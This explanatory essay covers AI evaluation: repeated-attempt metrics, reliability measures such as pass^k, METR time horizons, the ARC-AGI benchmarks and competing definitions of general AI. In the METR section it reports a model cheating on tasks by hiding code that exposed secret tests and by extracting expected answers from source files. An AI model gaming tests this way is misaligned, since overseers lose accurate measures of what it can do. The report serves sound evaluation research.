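Yue and colleagues seem to be right that most of the improvement in these experiments came from models more often solving problems they could already solve, and that training often left a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Their broader conclusion is hard to accept, because in later work at least some problems became newly solvable and better training reduced the losses. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because this training is expensive. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison on o1, because the company has not released its base model.

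### Buying more attempts

If a base model can match a trained one by trying hundreds of times, a user could skip the training and pay for the extra attempts instead. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues studied how much repeated attempts help. They gave an open DeepSeek model a set of real bugs from public software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

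On many tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts led to roughly the same number of additional solved problems. If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 30 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. The actual gains were slower, so the bugs must have varied greatly in difficulty. If the model fixes a bug once in a thousand attempts on average, it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of fixing it.

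Pass@k also requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Software projects have automated tests, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. But a person who asks for legal advice 250 times has no similar way to pick out the good answer.

Majority voting is one way to choose an answer without a checker. If a model gets a sum right 30% of the time and scatters its mistakes over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will usually get the most votes. But if it makes the same mistake 40% of the time, more attempts only make that mistake more certain to win. Brown and colleagues found that voting, and choosing with a second model trained to rate answers, both stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. The model was still producing new correct answers, but these methods couldn't identify them.

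Tests need to be more accurate when a model makes more attempts, because each attempt is another chance for them to accept a broken program. If a set of tests wrongly accepts 1% of broken programs, a thousand attempts at a problem that the model can't solve will produce about ten false successes.

### Getting it right every time

Many users care more about whether a model succeeds on every attempt than whether it succeeds at least once in k attempts, which is what pass@k measures. For example, an airline that lets an AI agent change bookings needs the agent to follow the rules with every customer.

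The benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench), which the company Sierra released in 2024, measures this kind of reliability. An agent deals with simulated customers of a shop or an airline and has to obey the company's policies while using its booking or order system. The measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

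The paper reported that GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. On the shop tasks, it had less than a 25% chance of getting the same task right in all eight attempts.

Model B from the earlier table is better if one success in ten attempts is enough. But it would succeed ten times in a row on only about five problems in a million, compared with 21% of problems for Model A, so it is useless when all ten attempts have to work.

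An average success rate can hide how consistently a system succeeds on each task. One system might always succeed on half of its tasks and always fail on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both score 50% on a single attempt. If one success in eight attempts is enough, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.6%. If all eight attempts have to succeed, the first scores 50% and the second 0.4%. The first system is much easier to work with once people learn which tasks to give it.

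### Time horizons

METR's time horizon combines reliability with the length of a task. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in 2025. They had skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each one took. They then had AI agents attempt the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Epoch's index also uses:

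chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It refers to the time a person needs for the task, not the time the AI spends on it, which may be much shorter.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the curve, with β at about 0.4. The model should succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 39% of ten-hour tasks. For 95% success, the tasks would have to take a person less than two minutes. That last number is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the shape of the curve, but it does show that a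 model with a five-hour horizon can be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50% success rate is a low bar for a technology whose chief weakness has been reliability. He wants to see the results at 95% and 99%. But measuring 99% success requires a great many tasks, all scored flawlessly, because a single faulty task could account for the remaining 1%.

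Most of the values in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a minimum.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

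At 80% success, Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, still few for measuring a horizon of 12 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where its ability stopped. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

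The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, unless METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

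### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. It hid code in its early submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, for example, and on another task it dug out the source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts, as METR (2026) explained:

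| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gave a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether it could. METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement. Other benchmark results led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that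 this did not change its conclusions.)

METR replaced its time horizon plot in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

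### Benchmarks and real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unlike real jobs for the horizon to mean much. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and, as METR acknowledges, few penalize mistakes.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own research that allow a rough comparison with METR's results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. That puts the 50% horizon at OpenAI at about two hours, compared with 12 or 16 hours on METR's tasks. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

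Part of this gap comes from how people measure the time. A skilled newcomer takes much longer on METR's tasks than someone who already knows the project, perhaps up to ten times as long, and a company's researchers know their own projects. Naam thinks the gap is too large for familiarity alone to explain.

Success rates also vary widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon averages over these differences, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail at a ten-minute task of a kind it does poorly.

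### When the first attempt has to work

In some cases the strict view is right, and going from ten attempts to one only saves money. If a programmer has good tests and each attempt costs five cents, a model that needs ten attempts does the same job as one that needs a single attempt, for 45 cents more. Falling prices will shrink that difference.

Other tasks don't allow a second attempt. An agent that sends a customer's money to the wrong account can't run the transfer again and keep the better result. A system that succeeds at such a task 30% of the time can't do it in practice, because nobody would let it try. Raising its success rate to 99.9% makes the task possible for the first time, though this may or may not require a new principle.

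On long tasks, a small gain on each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing, as in the ten-step task used to explain sudden jumps in scores. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this to explain how reinforcement learning could produce abilities that look new. By practising problems it can already solve, a model gets better at the individual steps, and it can then complete longer chains of steps that it had always failed. On this account, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because training only sharpens existing skills, but the model can then solve problems it could not have solved before in any practical number of attempts.

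METR's trend could come from the same process. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord explored the idea that the chance of a fatal error is the same in every minute of a task. If so, halving that chance would double the time horizon, and an exponential trend would need only a steady fall in the error rate, with no new kind of ability. But the idea doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.5 very well. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. The model failed at too many short tasks and succeeded at too many long ones for length alone to explain its mistakes. Some of its failures probably came from missing skills, which more attempts won't fix.

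Even on a long chain of steps, needing fewer attempts amounts to a new ability only if nobody can check the work along the way. Suppose a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, so it finishes the whole chain about once in a million runs. If a test after every step shows whether it worked, the model can repeat that step until it passes, and it will finish the chain in about 40 single-step tries. A company that can write those tests may not need a more reliable model.

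## The ARC tests: scoring how efficiently a system learns

A test of general intelligence should reward a system for learning quickly, not for what it already knew. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed a formula that does this and published a set of puzzles with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Two more ARC tests have followed, and in September 2026 an AI model scored 99.9% on the latest.

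### Chollet's formula

Because developers can buy skill with practice or built-in knowledge, Chollet's formula divides by both. Leaving out some detail, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

A system gets credit for a task only if it reaches a chosen level of skill, and some tasks can carry more weight than others.

Chollet uses "scope" to mean the set of tasks included in the average. A program might be intelligent when the scope is board games but not when it is housework, so a measure of general intelligence needs a broad scope. He suggests using the tasks that people can do, since no system learns every conceivable task well.

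Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution a system can't get from its practice. Suppose a robot practises driving on dry roads. If the test is on another dry road, the difficulty is close to zero because the simplest rule that worked during practice will work again. The difficulty is higher if the test is on ice, where that rule isn't enough.

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system had before it started practising. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice, so repeating an example adds no experience if the system has already learned everything from it.

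Suppose two robots pass the test on ice, which has an invented generalisation difficulty of 0.6 for both. The other numbers here are also invented. The first robot started with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. Experts in winter driving programmed the second, which started with prior knowledge of 0.7 and needed experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or 0.5. The robots drive equally well, but on this task the first is four times as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

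Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. Even a rough estimate would require a list of the tasks and a way to tell how much of each solution a neural network already contains. Choosing the tasks and their weights is also a matter of judgement.

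ARC is Chollet's practical substitute. If all test-takers start with the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, those who solve more new tasks must be learning more efficiently. Most later disputes are about whether these conditions hold.

### Coloured grids

Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making objects fall or deleting all but the largest shape. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The rules rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and shapes have an inside and an outside. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

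Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run the tests and an annual contest. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the early results. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through huge numbers of programs built from hand-written parts. The best contest score in 2024 was 53.5%, and the gains came from test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters to a puzzle's examples before answering. Language models without built-in reasoning did badly regardless of size, and still did in March 2026.

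Reasoning models did much better. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76% in its efficient mode and 88% in its expensive mode, which cost about $30 and $3,000 per puzzle, respectively, according to Science News. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% in the foundation's tests at $11.64 per puzzle, about 260 times less than o3's expensive mode. The foundation uses a higher estimate for o3, $4,500 per puzzle, and puts the saving at 390-fold. Much of the saving probably came from making fewer attempts, since o3's expensive mode had generated 1,024 answers to each puzzle.

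Small networks can be cheaper still. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles. Training it and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about $12 for 400 puzzles, or three cents each, a thousandth of what o3's efficient mode cost per puzzle for about the same score. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a lower score achieved for less than the cost of one o3 answer.

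These savings are less impressive than they look. Both small networks were tested on ARC's public puzzles, while o3 was tested on hidden ones. Cognizant's researchers also designed their network around the puzzles, for instance by preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids. Chollet's formula would subtract this built-in knowledge, but cost per puzzle doesn't account for it. A thousandfold saving can therefore come partly from researchers' understanding of the test, and the resulting network can only solve ARC puzzles.

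ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid puzzle but requires more steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without reasoning scored 0% at launch and reasoning systems scored in single figures, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. A higher price didn't guarantee a better result. eWeek listed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.3% for 0.4 cents per puzzle and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.3% for 8 cents.

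*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest scored 24%. It describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve its program for a puzzle. The winning team, from Nvidia, combined test-time training with artificially generated puzzles.

A company could also use artificial puzzles to beat the test without making its model a better learner. The model can invent new ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check its answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few hidden puzzles will differ much from ones it has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this has happened with both grid tests, "either incidentally or intentionally".

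The foundation's evidence comes from a test in which it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how many points that familiarity added to its score.

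### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by exploring. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

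Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that training on imitations of the public games helps less.

The score depends on how many moves a system needs when it meets a game for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rules, starting with the score for a completed level:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A system that beats the baseline can score at most 115%, which limits how much one lucky shortcut can distort the average. (The formula in the foundation's paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, though the paper's text also gives 115%.) A system scores zero on any level it fails to complete.

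The game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The fifth level therefore counts five times as much as the first. Here is a five-level game in which the human baseline is 10 moves on every level:

| Level | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 4 | 0.25 |
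| 5 | Fails | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 15 | 2.50 |

The AI completes 80% of the levels but scores 2.5 ÷ 15, or 16.7%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. This cap stops a system from making up for a failed final level with very fast play earlier. The overall result is the average across games.

Both the squaring and the weights lower the score. Without the squaring, the same AI would get 30%. If every level also counted equally, it would get 45%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half marks are too generous for a system that needs twice as many moves as a person. That is reasonable, but Chollet's theory doesn't require a square rather than, say, a power of 1.5. The weights are easier to justify, since the first level of each game is a tutorial that a system can occasionally finish by luck.

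To save money, the foundation also stops a run once the system has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A system that would have finished with six times as many therefore scores zero, though finishing would have earned it less than 3%.

These choices most affect the scores of systems in the middle of the scale. A system that completes nothing scores 0% under any of these rules, and one that matches the human baseline on every level scores 100%.

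### Second-best and median players

The human numbers come from members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it.

When ARC Prize (2026) announced at launch that "Humans score 100%", it meant that people had solved every game, not that a typical person can. The public-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 games completed out of 342 started, or 42%, and the private games are harder. A system that scores 100% is therefore doing much better than the average person tested.

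At first, the human baseline for a level was the second-lowest number of moves anyone had needed. This rewarded luck. In at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which route was shortest, so a good player who guessed wrong could not match the baseline. In 2026 the foundation changed the baseline to the median player's number of moves. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that very good play on some levels could make up for one bad level.

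The new baseline raises the score of a system near human level by many more percentage points than that of a poor one. If the second-best player finished a level in 8 moves and the median player in 10, an AI that took 10 moves would score 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one. An AI that took 100 moves would go from 0.64% to 1%.

ARC Prize says that the new rules raised the scores of both people and AI by about half a percentage point. That can't be right for most AI systems of the time, because the best of them scored only 0.5% after the change.

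The median also includes only the people who completed the level, not everyone who tried it. In one public game, only two of the 14 players finished, so on the last level of a game like that, the "median human" is one of the best players in the group.

### From half a percent to 99.9%

For the first few months, the best AI models could barely play. These are their scores on hidden games in the foundation's own harness:

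| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games to find out why the spring models failed. Most often, a model noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one key turned a container and another poured paint but never combined the two to copy the target pattern. Models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

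Models sometimes completed a level with a false theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while believing that clicking teleported its character, because that level could be completed without understanding the real rule. The second level required the real rule, which was to push shapes into matching places. The model never recovered, and it scored 2% on that game.

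Astra rarely had this trouble. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote terse notes in its own shorthand, recording details such as the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's memory features.

In the second harness, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. That is still true of systems that try moves blindly.

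The foundation takes the Astra result as support for counting moves, but it could equally be evidence that counting moves matters less than expected. If models either fail to understand a game or play it efficiently, simply counting completed levels would rank them in much the same order.

Astra learned these games in fewer moves than people did, but at a much higher cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus if they finished. It also estimated that the electricity to run a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but comparing that with Astra's cost overstates the gap, because OpenAI's price covers much more than electricity.

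In the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, but cost only $26,098 and scored 62.7% at maximum effort. A likely explanation is that the model reasoned more about each move but needed far fewer moves.

### Keeping the reasoning between moves

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. The standard one keeps any notes the model writes but discards the hidden reasoning behind each move. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning. It also uses compaction, which summarises the older part of a long session instead of cutting it off.

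A dispute over these settings began with the previous model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8% in the foundation's harness and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the model together with the software around it.

In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or filled with knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. When Astra came out, the foundation published both results and said it would do the same for later models.

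Many people then compared the wrong numbers. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. The fairer comparisons are these:

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | 99.9% |

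Constantin's best evidence that the harness matters is a run with Astra's reasoning effort set to "none". Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. But this doesn't show that the score came from the harness "not the model", because Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings. Most of the difference between the two models' scores must come from the models themselves.

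The Provider Adapter also seems closer to the conditions in which people played. A person who works out on the third move that a red square is a door still remembers why on the fourth. The standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down before it forgets, which is a useful ability but isn't quite the same as learning a game. Its shared rules do make it easier to compare companies.

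Harnesses built specifically for the games are a more serious problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. The foundation therefore keeps public-game results off its official leaderboard and lists scores from custom harnesses separately, without checking them.

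The foundation also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as a test of the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help.

### What a move doesn't count

The score counts a player's moves, but not its thinking or the internal programs it runs. Two systems that each finish a level in ten moves get the same score, even if one finds the solution immediately and the other simulates a million possible games before its first move.

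The foundation calls its decision to use the number of moves as a proxy for data, time, computing and risk "opinionated". It argues that the number of moves reflects how much experience of the game a system needed, and that trying every option takes many moves. It also tried to prevent success through random play by requiring that such play beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries, but random play beats the easy first level of one public game about once in 355 tries.

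The score leaves out computing, but ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots it against each system's cost, so a system that simulates a million games should at least look expensive. This is a fair answer to the objection about hidden reasoning. Keeping computing out of the score also fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, which doesn't include it either.

Chollet's formula divides by everything relevant that a system knew at the start, but the move count leaves out this prior knowledge and covers only what the system experiences during the game. Astra started the games with its pretraining, and people started with years of experience, often including other video games. The foundation tried to make the comparison fair by leaving out words, numbers and familiar symbols and avoiding resemblances to existing games.

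That helps only if developers don't train on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* counts training on large numbers of similar artificial games as overfitting, and says that the official leaderboard will discount such gains "to the extent possible". In practice, little can be done because outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knows, for example, whether Astra was trained on such games.

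Astra scored 99.9% on private games that it should never have seen and whose rules differ from those of the public ones, so it can't have memorised the solutions unless they leaked. The foundation accepts a small risk of leaks because it has to send the games through the companies' own systems to test their models. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of invented games, that practice would still have had to carry over to unfamiliar rules. This would be a kind of general learning, though narrower and more expensive than the score suggests. Testing Astra on new tasks in a completely different format would be a better check than another set of hidden games.

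The format is narrow. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove a system was general AI. It repeated this in September, when OpenAI's launch of Astra prompted claims that general AI had arrived, though it also called the result a "material milestone".

The foundation's position has been fairly consistent, though someone could accuse it of moving the goalposts. It builds tests around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, and expects to replace each test as systems improve. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026), written when frontier models still scored below 1%, the foundation will stop when it can't find any more such tasks. The weakness of this standard is that the foundation might stop finding them because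 it has run out of ideas, even if some remain.

ARC-AGI-3 now has almost no room left to measure progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, and the foundation confirmed the result, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The new model scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on an index of programming ability. Learning a short game quickly evidently doesn't guarantee reliable work on a long task, since users complained that the model stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions or repeated the same steps in a loop.

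TBPN Digest reported in March that the ARC Prize Foundation had begun work on ARC-AGI-4 and was planning a fifth version. In April the foundation was looking for an engineer to lead the fourth, according to OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026). After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Either would be hard to score by counting moves, because there is no fixed goal at which to stop counting and no ordinary people have already reached one.

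## Defining general AI and scoring the distance to it

The ARC Prize Foundation and the people who said in September 2026 that general AI had arrived can both be right, because people use "general AI" to mean different things.

According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in "complexity and speed". The original definition therefore included one kind of efficiency, but later definitions dropped it. Science News reports that early versions covered everything a person can do, including making coffee and fixing a car, but that when robots lagged behind, most researchers narrowed the meaning to whatever a person can do at a computer. Some later narrowed it further, to most of the "economically valuable" part of that.

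### Reward across every computable environment

The most ambitious formal definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defines each part mathematically. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.

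intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same measure of information Chollet uses. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

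Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 15. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple one adds 0.5 ÷ 32 to its score. An agent that earns all the reward in the complicated one adds 1 ÷ 32,768, or 512 times less. Deep Blue therefore scores very poorly, because it excels in one complicated environment but is useless in all the simple ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

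They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights largely determine an agent's score. If most of the problems people care about are complicated, an agent could score highly by doing well in simple environments where nobody needs it.

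As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the score exactly. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by generating environments at random. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) still called building a practical test "not straightforward".

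### Whether limits belong in the definition

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition does not need to include them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

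Legg and Hutter's measure counts sample efficiency, because an agent that learns quickly scores higher, but it doesn't count compute. Chollet's later measure also leaves compute out. Legg and Hutter did agree that getting more intelligence from each unit of computing is a key goal for the field.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that by "insufficient" he means that the system has limited memory and processing time, has to work in real time, and faces tasks its designers can't specify in advance.

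The two definitions differ most over AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that might explain what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's formula, but it isn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition, because it never has to work with insufficient resources.

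The rat is a good argument against dividing achievement by brain size, but it doesn't refute Wang, who requires a system to cope with limits, as both the rat and the person do. His definition is, however, hard to score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that by adaptation he means the effort more than the outcome, so a system can adapt as well as its resources allow and still fail. A benchmark that records only successes would miss such adaptation.

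Others have followed Wang's approach. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) also treats intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. That standard is demanding because a scientist has to discover things nobody knows from a limited number of experiments. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes limits on energy, time and memory in its definition, and adds that what a system stores must help it predict or act, so an enormous table of random numbers isn't intelligent.

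### Jobs, prices and forecasts

Economic definitions avoid the question of what intelligence is. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress would be the fraction they could do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that, like Nilsson's, leaves out cost.

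In its surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, AI Impacts says high-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Under this definition, a price cut alone can be enough to reach general AI. If a machine did the last remaining task perfectly for $30 and a person charged $20, the machine would not qualify. At $3 it would qualify without any new abilities. It could also stop qualifying if wages fell.

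Small changes in wording can greatly change the forecasts in these surveys. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is hard to distinguish from its tasks, so at least one of the two forecasts can't be very reliable.

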